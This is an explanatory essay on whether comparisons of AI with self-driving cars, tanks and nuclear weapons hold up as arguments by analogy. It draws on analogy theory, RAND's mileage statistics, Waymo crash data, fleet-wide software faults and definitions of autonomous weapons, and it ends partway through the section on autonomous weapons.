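# Comparing AI with Self-Driving Cars, Tanks and Nuclear Weapons: What the Analogies Show and Where They Mislead

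## What does an argument by analogy claim?

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with older machines when they argue about how dangerous it is, who should control it and what governments should do about it. A comparison becomes an argument by analogy when someone draws a conclusion from it. The arguer points out that an unfamiliar thing (the target) resembles a familiar one (the source) in some respects, and infers that they share a further property. Three common sources in debates about AI are cars (with or without a human driver), tanks and nuclear weapons.

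In a July 2023 blog post, reprinted in part by the website OODA Loop, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared AI to cars. He wrote that the first crash happened soon after the first automobiles appeared, but "we didn't ban cars". Instead, people adopted speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws. In his view, AI is now at the stage cars were at before seat belts. A blunter version of the argument is that cars became safe after early accidents, so AI will too.

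The tank analogy entered the debate in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, were in a dispute over whether the company could forbid certain military uses of it. *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, an essay in a partisan newsletter, describes a hypothetical tank manufacturer that objects to a war and whose tanks then won't start. It argues that because nobody would accept this from a tank maker, nobody should accept it from the maker of an AI model. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, illustrates the same principle with Raytheon's missiles and Lockheed Martin's planes, and calls it entirely defensible. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, also says that companies should not have such power over American foreign policy, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley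 has the Pentagon all wrong*. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down the penalty that the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic. According to the press reports that CDR Salamander (2026) quotes in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, she found unlawful retaliation and a lack of due process, so her ruling did not settle whether the tank argument is right.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that releasing large models with open weights is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published so that anyone can run or alter it. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report the remark in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*. The implied argument is that nobody should be able to download a very capable model, just as nobody should be able to buy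 a nuclear weapon over the counter.

These arguments are about different dangers. Gates's car argument is about accidents, in which the machine fails although nobody meant any harm, and the question is how many failures a society should tolerate while it learns. The newsletter's tank argument is about use. The tank works perfectly, or would if its maker allowed it to, and the main question is who may command it. Hinton's comparison is about possession. If a machine is destructive enough, it is dangerous for the wrong people to have it at all, so the question is who may have one.

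A government could accept all three arguments without contradicting itself. It could write safety standards for AI as it did for cars, insist on commanding its own military AI as it commands its tanks, and forbid publication of the most capable models. Problems arise when someone uses one argument to answer another. For example, seat belts don't address Hinton's concern, because they protect people from a driver's mistake and he is worried about buyers who intend harm. The newsletter essay keeps the questions separate. It answers the objection that AI, unlike a tank, can produce confident falsehoods by saying that the military can test for reliability and that the dispute is over who decides.

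What an analogy claims also depends on which property of the machine the arguer applies to AI. According to Fortune (2023), Gates's post also likened AI to nuclear weapons, as another invention that frightened the public and that people then brought under control with guardrails. Gates was relying on the idea that people had learned to live with the bomb, whereas Hinton's comparison relied on the idea that no shop should sell it.

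### The form of the inference

Written out, the inference has three lines:

1. The source has features F and property P.
2. The target has features F.
3. So the target probably has P.

In Hinton's argument, F is something like enormous destructive power in a form that a seller cannot take back, and P is that nobody should sell it openly. P is a judgement about what people ought to do, as it is in the tank argument, whereas "became safe" is a factual claim, but the form of the argument is the same in both cases. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives almost the same scheme and stresses that the conclusion never follows with certainty.

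Analogies vary greatly in how much they support their conclusions. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. He drew the modest conclusion that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants. Bartha suggests that Reid was perhaps arguing for some degree of probability, though he offered very weak support for it. Bartha notes that people use many other analogies only to show that an idea is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is probable. Someone who says that AI might become safe the way cars did need not be claiming more than that. But speakers easily slip from saying that it "might" to saying that it "will", which requires far more support.

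The philosopher of science Mary Hesse supplied the usual terms in 1966, borrowing some of them from the economist John Maynard Keynes. She laid out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The positive analogy is the set of features the two are known to share, and the negative analogy is the set in which they are known to differ. The neutral analogy is everything true of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out for the target. P always starts in the neutral analogy, because there would be nothing to infer if we already knew whether the target had it.

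Research moves items out of the neutral group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, which matched real hydrogen atoms well but failed for atoms with more than one electron. The less people know about a target, the larger its neutral group, and for a new technology the group is very large. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument about the planets because too much that might matter was unknown. The philosopher Susan Stebbing was kinder to Reid because he had claimed so little.

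Hesse's table can also be read in two directions. The rows show resemblances between source and target, while the source column shows how the source's own features are related, for instance whether one causes another. Most of the later debate is about which of these matters more to the strength of the argument.

### Why counting similarities settles nothing

Counting similarities and differences is too lax a test of an analogy, because some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant added some probability to the conclusion, and textbooks still advise that more similarities make an analogy stronger and more differences make it weaker. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows the problem. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, shares its formal properties with "is congruent with", said of line segments. Each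 relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and, if it holds between A and B and between B and C, holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups. Nobody would conclude that congruent lines do too, however many such formal likenesses someone listed, because none of them has anything to do with why swans gather.

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) distinguished attributes, which describe one thing (a star is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (a planet revolves around a star). On her theory, people who understand an analogy carry over the relations and drop most of the attributes. When someone likens the atom to the solar system, listeners infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it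 to drive something else, whatever their shapes.

The sun is more massive than the planets and also hotter, but only the difference in mass carries over when we compare the solar system to an atom. Gentner argued that this is because mass belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and orbit, so that a change in one changes the rest, while temperature is not part of it. She called the preference for relations in such systems systematicity. She called comparisons that share looks but no relations mere appearance matches, and thought they explained very little.

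Her theory helps in assessing the tank argument, which compares relations: a firm sells a tool to the state, the state commands its forces, and elected officials answer for what those forces do. If these relations also hold for an AI company, it is no objection that a language model has no armour, tracks or gun.

A fuller structural match does not always make an argument by analogy stronger. Consider the argument that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more completely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Antarctica is better evidence for life on Mars then than now. Gentner's theory mainly explains how people interpret a comparison, and a person can interpret a comparison correctly even when the argument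 based on it is bad.

Bartha's articulation model, published in 2010, therefore starts with the source column, where there must be a clear connection between F and P. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means that no known difference between source and target breaks it. A difference that does break it is called a critical disanalogy, and other differences, however striking, don't undermine the argument.

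The connection does not have to be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its crooked path, its noise and its smell of sulphur, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no mechanism, but he had a strong pattern of properties occurring together, and he called for an experiment to test the prediction.

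Courts reason this way about dangerous products. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could foresee the harm, and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had examined the crane and knew about the defects. The judges treated the lift like the bottle, although it looks more like a crane, because neither victim could have checked for the danger, and the duty to take care depended on that.

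Philosophers disagree about whether demands like Bartha's can yield a general rule. John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that they cannot, and that even a real causal link in the source is not enough. Sound travels through air and ocean waves through water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have a medium too, which they called the ether. The link between waves and a medium was real for sound and water, but it did not hold for light, and the comparison gave physicists no way to discover that. For Norton, the strength of each analogy depends on the particular facts that support it. Bartha (2020) concedes that no universal formal scheme exists.

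For someone judging an argument about AI, the difference between the two accounts matters less than what they share, which is that both require checking facts about the target. The ether example also shows that passing Bartha's test can mean little, because the test rules out only differences that people already know about.

### Three jobs for one comparison

Some analogies are meant only to illustrate an idea. Such an analogy only has to be clear, and dropping it would remove no evidence. When an analogy is meant to support a conclusion, the link between F and P has to hold. An analogy can also supply a case for a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases (the reference class). If n technologies looked dangerous at first and k of them became safe, the base rate is k/n. Using this rate doesn't require knowing why those technologies became safe, but the reference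 class has to be a fair one.

Gates's few lines on cars do all of this. His description of a time before speed limits and seat belts illustrates how unsettled things are now. His remark that nobody banned cars supports a policy. "We've done it before", followed by cars, personal computers and the internet, hints at a base rate.

The list gives a weak base rate because it has only three technologies, all of which, by his account, left people better off. A fair count would also include asbestos and leaded petrol, which many countries eventually banned. The car alone is one case, so a frequency based on it can only be 0 or 100 percent.

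The choice of source can affect the conclusion of an argument by analogy as much as the choice of cases. Supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software, where public access to the code let many people find and fix its flaws. Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* reports that Lessig, a Harvard law professor, calls that argument "obviously fallacious" and objects that nobody tried to protect the world from nuclear weapons by distributing them widely. Exchanging analogies will not settle the disagreement, which is about whether wide access to AI does more to help people repair a dangerous model or to help them misuse it.

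### The car argument with its premises written out

Take the blunt version again: cars became safe after early accidents, so AI will too. The source is the car, the target is AI, and P is becoming safe. The only feature F that the sentence mentions is a record of early accidents. But accidents do not make anything safe. A machine can go on hurting people for decades, or people can give up on it. What joins early accidents to later safety is a process in which failures lead somebody to change the machine, the road or the law, and every item on Gates's list is a change of that sort. The process depends on four things:

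1. Failures are small. Each one harms few people, so that a society can afford as many as it takes to learn.
2. Failures are visible. People notice when one happens and can trace it to a cause.
3. Failures are survivable. Even the worst leaves in place the people and institutions that would have to learn from it.
4. Failures are corrected. Somebody has the knowledge, the motive and the authority to change something, and the change still works on the next generation of machines.

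These are easy to confuse. Smallness concerns ordinary failures, while survivability concerns the worst one. A technology could have thousands of trivial mishaps and also a slight chance of a disaster from which nobody recovers, and its record of mishaps would then be poor evidence about the disaster. Visibility and correction are also separate, since a regulator may know of a fault for years and lack the power to order a repair. Correction also has to keep up with changes in the technology, because a fix for last year's model is of little use if this year's fails in a new way.

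The complete argument is then a good deal longer than the slogan. Early cars had accidents. Those accidents were small, visible, survivable and corrected, and that is why cars became safe. The failures of AI are of the same kind and will stay so. Therefore AI will probably become safe. The slogan gives the first step and the last. The claim about AI's failures is the one most open to dispute, and no amount of motoring history can establish it. (Whether cars did become safe in this way is a separate question of fact.)

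Writing out the premises makes it easier to say which differences matter. The fact that cars have wheels and language models do not has no bearing on the argument. A more serious difference comes from Gates himself, who wrote in his annual letter of January 2026 that "AI will change society the most" of all human creations, the car included, as Fortune (2026) reported. This difference alone does not defeat the analogy, since a technology could transform everything and still fail in small and visible ways. It would defeat the analogy if such wide use meant that a single fault could strike millions of people at once, because failures would then no longer be small. Similarities, too, matter only if they bear on the premises. Companies build both cars and AI for profit, and both alarmed the public at first, but ten more similarities of that sort would not strengthen any of the four premises.

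An analogy can fail even if its conclusion is true, which critics sometimes overlook. If a critic shows that an AI failure could be too large to survive, then self-driving cars are no guide to whether AI will become safe. But AI might still become safe in another way, such as through testing that catches the worst faults before release. The critic needs a separate argument to conclude that AI will stay dangerous.

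## What does the comparison with self-driving cars show?

The self-driving car is the closest of the three machines to an AI model, because AI does the driving. People have also counted its failures more carefully than those of the other two. Anyone can now hail a driverless car in several American cities, usually from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project.

People use the comparison with cars to support three arguments about AI. The human-baseline argument is that a machine is acceptable once it does a job more safely than the person it replaces. The learning argument is that the way to make a machine safe is to release it, see how it fails and fix it. The regulation argument is that licences, standards and recalls are enough to keep the danger tolerable.

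Gates makes the regulation argument about AI when he lists speed limits, licences and safety standards. His remark that nobody banned cars after the first crash is close to the learning argument. Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also draws lessons for AI in general. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she asks regulators to define the conditions in which a system that uses AI may operate, and to issue permits based on those conditions. She is less confident than Gates that existing institutions can manage this, because she thinks too few people in government agencies understand the technology.

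The human-baseline argument is easiest to find in debates about cars. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. The same reasoning applies whenever someone proposes giving an AI model a job that a person does now. Some defenders of autonomous weapons also use it when they compare those weapons with soldiers.

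### How many miles are enough?

The human-baseline argument requires measuring both the human and the machine. Comparing their death rates is hard because fatal crashes are rare. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

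Their simplest case assumes a perfect record. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of covering n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly as deadly as human driving, so that F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. It could still complete 100 million miles without a death through luck, and the chance of that is about one in three. The test has to be long enough to make such luck improbable. By the usual convention that means a chance of 5 percent:

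(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F). Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and so:

n = −ln 0.05 / F ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

If a car covers this distance without a death, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This means that a car no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a car that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

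A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if nobody dies. If one person dies, the same reasoning raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even if the cars killed people at a fifth of the rate human drivers do, there would be a 45 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

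More ambitious claims require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20 percent, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were really 20 percent safer than people, a tester would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. Counting injuries instead would reduce that to 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The human benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation and other kinds of testing, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

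### Waymo's record

Waymo's fleet has since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police records and cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report about a third of those to the police.

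| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

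Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but outside researchers found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. The reduction in this second group of crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one. These figures also depend on judgement, because the researchers had to decide for each crash whether an ordinary driver would have reported it. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies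 in those decisions may explain the San Francisco result.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When Waymo's software seemed to be at fault, the car had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

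It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. It has driven 271.3 million miles, but RAND's 275 million would be enough only if nobody had died, and Understanding AI describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was pulling into a car park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. RAND also used a national death rate that includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and freeways, whereas Waymo compares itself with cars on city streets. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would need more than fifty years to reach the 11 billion miles, although its fleet is growing fast.

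We can reasonably expect a car that causes so few serious injuries to cause fewer deaths too, because many fatal crashes are more severe versions of crashes that injure. This inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that hardly ever hurt anyone but was deadly when it did. Such a fault is plausible. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a possible example, in which a Waymo that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars built their record only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, so the record is weak evidence of how safe they would be on other roads.

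### Is the human driver the right comparison?

Even if the figures for deaths turn out as well as those for injuries, they may not hold worldwide. In 2018 Waymo's chief executive predicted that driverless cars would save 1.25 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who died on the world's roads. Bailey and Erickson (2019) object in *Selling AI* that cars that rely on lane markings and traffic lights won't do equally well everywhere. In India, for example, few roads have markings and many are in disrepair.

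They also argue that the comparison leaves out other ways to reduce road deaths. American road deaths peaked in 1937 relative to population and in 1972 in absolute numbers. Deaths then fell because of seat belts, airbags, better junctions and drunk-driving laws, none of which involved AI. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes another option, the Safe System approach, in which designers accept that drivers will make mistakes and try to build roads and vehicles so that those mistakes do not kill. Bailey and Erickson report that road deaths in Minnesota, which adopted the approach early, fell by 40 percent over ten years, though that figure alone does not show how much of the drop the approach caused.

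Waymo answers that society does not have to choose, since private investors pay for its cars and safer roads would help those cars too. That seems right as an argument for allowing driverless cars. If a driverless car is safer than the driver it replaces, being able to build roundabouts is no reason to ban it. But Bailey and Erickson's point counts against using the human baseline to claim that driverless cars are the only solution, or that governments should put them ahead of cheaper measures.

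Another objection is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called the human bar far too low in its headline on the IIHS study. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody can calculate such drivers' crash rate without knowing how many miles they drive, and that figure isn't known. Insurance data allow a partial check by separating out people who drive recent models. Waymo cites a study over 25 million miles in which injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

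In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post from December 2025, Schneier quotes two writers who compare driverless cars with drug trials and reach opposite conclusions. One, a neurosurgeon, points out that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo, and thinks driverless cars have reached that point. The other, a co-author of a book on autonomous driving, says that regulators would have halted any drug trial with so many deaths. On this view, a drug company could not excuse the deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

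Several of Schneier's readers replied that this misdescribes drug trials. People often die during a cancer trial, and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. By that standard, Waymo's record is a reason to continue. The objection is stronger if it is about consent and oversight. Patients agree to join a trial, and an independent committee can often stop it under rules the researchers set beforehand. Pedestrians in Phoenix never agreed to take part, and Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its software is ready for the road. A lower crash rate does not resolve those concerns, although pedestrians never consented to human drivers either.

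### Releasing early in order to learn

RAND also published a well-known case for releasing driverless cars early. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* summarises their finding that putting the cars on the road sooner, and so letting them improve sooner, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

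Suppose human drivers in an imaginary country kill 1,000 people a year. Cars that are 10 percent safer could replace them all today, and cars that are 90 percent safer will be ready in ten years. Releasing the first cars now saves 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the ten years. It saves more if engineers learn from real traffic and finish the better cars early. But if an early disaster turns the public against the technology, and a ban keeps the better cars off the road for two years after they are ready, the ban causes 1,800 deaths, more than early release prevented. The argument for early release therefore depends on how much engineers learn from real failures and how the public reacts to them. Cummings warned of such a reaction if a stalled driverless car ever kept a dying person from reaching hospital.

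Recent recalls suggest that the learning is real. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. By the time of the report, every affected car had new software. When Waymo reported a flooding fault in May 2026, all the affected cars already had an interim fix. According to The Next Web (2026), the school-bus recall covered more than 3,000 vehicles and the flooding recall 3,791. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another fault, reported by Waymo in July, that might cause its cars to drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA, the permanent repair was not ready, so Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on one.

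Ordinary cars never improved this quickly. In the United States, car deaths per head began to fall in 1937, after decades of crashes. An ordinary recall also depends on owners bringing their cars to a garage, and some never do. Waymo owns all its cars and can send the same correction to every one.

### One fault, a whole fleet

Shared software also carries a danger, since a single mistake can affect every car at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the first cars stalled at 8:57 p.m. and that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Some passengers waited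 for hours. The police reported no injuries, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless taxis, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

Human drivers make more mistakes than self-driving cars, but they make them separately, so a hundred of them will not all stop in the road one evening for the same reason. Their failures are independent, while those of cars that share a fault are correlated. Imagine 1,000 cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any given night. If they fail independently, about one car stalls each night, and 100 almost never stall on the same night. If they all share one fault, no cars stall on most nights, but about once in 1,000 nights the entire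 fleet does. Both cases average one stall a night, but only the shared fault can stop enough cars at once to block a city's ambulances.

Correlated failures also weaken the statistics. The RAND formula treats each mile as a separate trial, which is a fair approximation for everyday crashes because they depend on the traffic around one car. It works poorly for a fault that appears only when a network connection drops or a new software version goes out, because millions of miles without that trigger don't test for the fault. Waymo's record is therefore much stronger evidence about ordinary collisions than about events that affect the whole fleet.

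Cummings had described the problem on a smaller scale in 2023. One driver was trapped among 20 cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after the cars lost contact with their control centre. In her view, automation doesn't remove human error but moves it from drivers to programmers, whose mistakes stay hidden until something triggers them. She also noted that cars from many manufacturers brake suddenly for no visible reason, so similar methods may produce similar faults in different companies' products. Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Waymo now counts 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with the 169 expected at the human rate.

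The damage in Wuhan was limited because the cars stopped when they ran into trouble. But stopping is not always safe. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, a driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Outsiders also cannot easily check what happened in Wuhan. The Chinese government publishes no crash data for driverless cars, and a Berkeley professor quoted by Understanding AI says censors take down posts about the cars' failures. When such information is unavailable, engineers elsewhere have little chance to learn from an accident.

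### Trying the arguments on an AI model

Some uses of AI, such as reading chest X-rays, resemble driving closely enough for the human-baseline argument to work. Radiologists do the same job, so a model's error rate can be compared with theirs. Exposure can be measured in scans, as it is in miles for cars. One wrong reading harms one patient, although a fault in the software could repeat the error in many hospitals. A regulator could run RAND's calculation with scans instead of miles, and would need fewer of them, because a scan is far more likely to be misread than a mile of driving is to cause a death.

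Human performance is a much worse baseline for a general-purpose model than for a self-driving car. The model might draft a contract for one user and write software for the next, and no single profession does all of that. It might do better than people on most tasks, but comparing them task by task assumes that the model replaces a person who would otherwise have done the job. If a model helps a novice break into a computer network, it hasn't replaced an expert who would have broken in anyway, so the relevant baseline is what the novice could have done without it.

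Total harm also depends on how much a system is used. Bailey and Erickson point out that people may take extra trips once they no longer have to drive. A car that is five times safer per mile does as much harm as before if people travel five times as far in it. Such a large increase in travel is unlikely, but AI can make some work so cheap that people do far more of it. A model that makes a fifth as many errors per task as a person, but does a hundred times as many tasks, makes twenty times as many errors in total.

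There is also no good equivalent of the mile for AI. One could count questions, tasks or hours of use, but a request for a recipe and a request for help with a pathogen would each count as one question, despite their very different risks. Miles vary in risk too, though less, and Waymo accounts for this by comparing its cars with people who drive in the same districts. But Waymo does not face opponents who search for the situation its cars handle worst, whereas people who want to misuse a model can try thousands of wordings until one works. A model's failure rate in ordinary use will therefore greatly underestimate what a determined attacker can achieve.

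Even with a perfect unit of measurement, a clean record would be weak evidence about disasters. The 3.0 in RAND's calculation does not depend on miles. After any period without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the underlying rate would produce no more than about three failures in another period of the same length. That is acceptable for road deaths, because human drivers cause three deaths in 275 million miles, but not for catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a rate of three per decade, and applying even that limit to the next ten years assumes that future models will behave like past ones.

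The harm that one failure of an AI model can do depends partly on what its operators choose to connect it to. For self-driving cars, the number of people in and around a car limits the harm from a single crash, and the size of the fleet limits the harm from a shared fault. Cummings wrote that a language model "may give you nonsense" while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast holds if a person checks every output before acting on it, but not if the model runs a hospital's systems or a power grid unsupervised. The argument for learning from failures is sound in the first case, but in the second, one failure could do more harm than the lesson is worth.

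These differences weaken Cummings's argument for regulation less than Gates's, because she asks for limits on where a system may operate. A regulator could approve a model only for reading X-rays, much as Waymo's cars drive only in certain cities and stopped using freeways when a fault appeared there. Regulators would also need better records than they have for cars. IIHS found that American companies must report driverless crashes but not driverless miles. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

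Recalls can work for AI as they do for self-driving cars only if the developer keeps control of the model. Waymo can correct all its cars because it owns them, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can likewise change or withdraw it for all users in a day. A company that has published the weights can't do this, because other people hold copies and can keep using the faulty version for as long as they like.

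## What does the comparison with tanks show?

A tank is built to use force. Its crew acts under orders, and when the tank kills people, its commanders usually meant it to. The important question is whether each attack was lawful. It makes little sense to ask how many deaths per mile to accept from tanks, as people do for driverless cars. Under the law of war, commanders may aim only at fighters and military objects, a rule lawyers call distinction. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also call off an attack if they expect it to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain.

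Better engineering makes tanks, like cars, less likely to have accidents, such as rolling over on a slope or crushing a parked car. But it also makes tanks more destructive in battle, and whether that is good depends on who commands them and whom they attack.

Some harm falls between accident and intended use, as when a weapon works but hits the wrong people. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls this an unintended engagement and tells designers to make it acceptably rare, but adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A driverless car can usually stop when the situation is unclear, but a ship's gun that held its fire in every unclear situation might let through a missile that sinks the ship.

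### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An ordinary tank is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew chooses the targets. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the category of all tanks of a given model does not.

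By this definition, autonomous weapons are about forty years old. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 podcast interview hosted by Schneider, Michael Horowitz said that about 40 militaries had deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. Horowitz is a professor who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships. If more missiles approach than people can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks out the missiles and shoots at them.

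Horowitz also described a newer kind of weapon, a munition with an image classifier trained on pictures of, say, Russian tanks. The munition flies to an area, checks images until it finds a Russian tank, and destroys the tank. Nobody can recall it after launch. It is autonomous under the directive because the operator has chosen only a type of target.

Others define autonomous weapons differently. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that none of the weapons now used in Ukraine is fully autonomous, because a person is still involved at some point. Horowitz objects that nobody knows what "fully autonomous" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, partly blames such disagreements for the slow progress of international talks that began more than a decade ago. According to Transformer, 130 countries have supported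 some form of binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that dozens of states want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or that operate without "meaningful human control", another phrase with no agreed definition.

### Is an autonomous weapon like a Waymo?

Schneider compared a drone that does better than a sleep-deprived soldier "on their fifth cigarette" to a Waymo that drives better than a person. Horowitz replied that the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons are "not that persuasive" if the weapon really is better than the soldier at hitting a specific target and people remain responsible and accountable for the use of force. He did not think large language models were ready for this job, and he said it was hard even to work out how to test them for it.

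The comparison also depends on what the weapon replaces, because a weapon could be better than an artillery shell but worse than a soldier. The interview's subtitle compares the "warbot" with a shell, not a soldier. A shell has no judgement, so a guided weapon can easily improve on it, and Horowitz thinks that even the guided weapons of the 1980s were far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. But a soldier may notice that a tank's crew is surrendering or that a bus has pulled up beside it, while the classifier only identifies whether the object is a Russian tank. Horowitz points out that a missile built to home in on radars will strike one on the roof of a hospital.

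**Testing.** Transformer rejects the comparison because Waymo collected data over millions of miles, ran rigorous evaluations and still drives only in places it has carefully mapped, and nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons. This is a strong objection to giving a general-purpose model control of a drone, but a weaker one to the Phalanx, which has a narrow task, usually works over open water and has been in use for decades. Even so, in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target for it. The crew ejected and survived.

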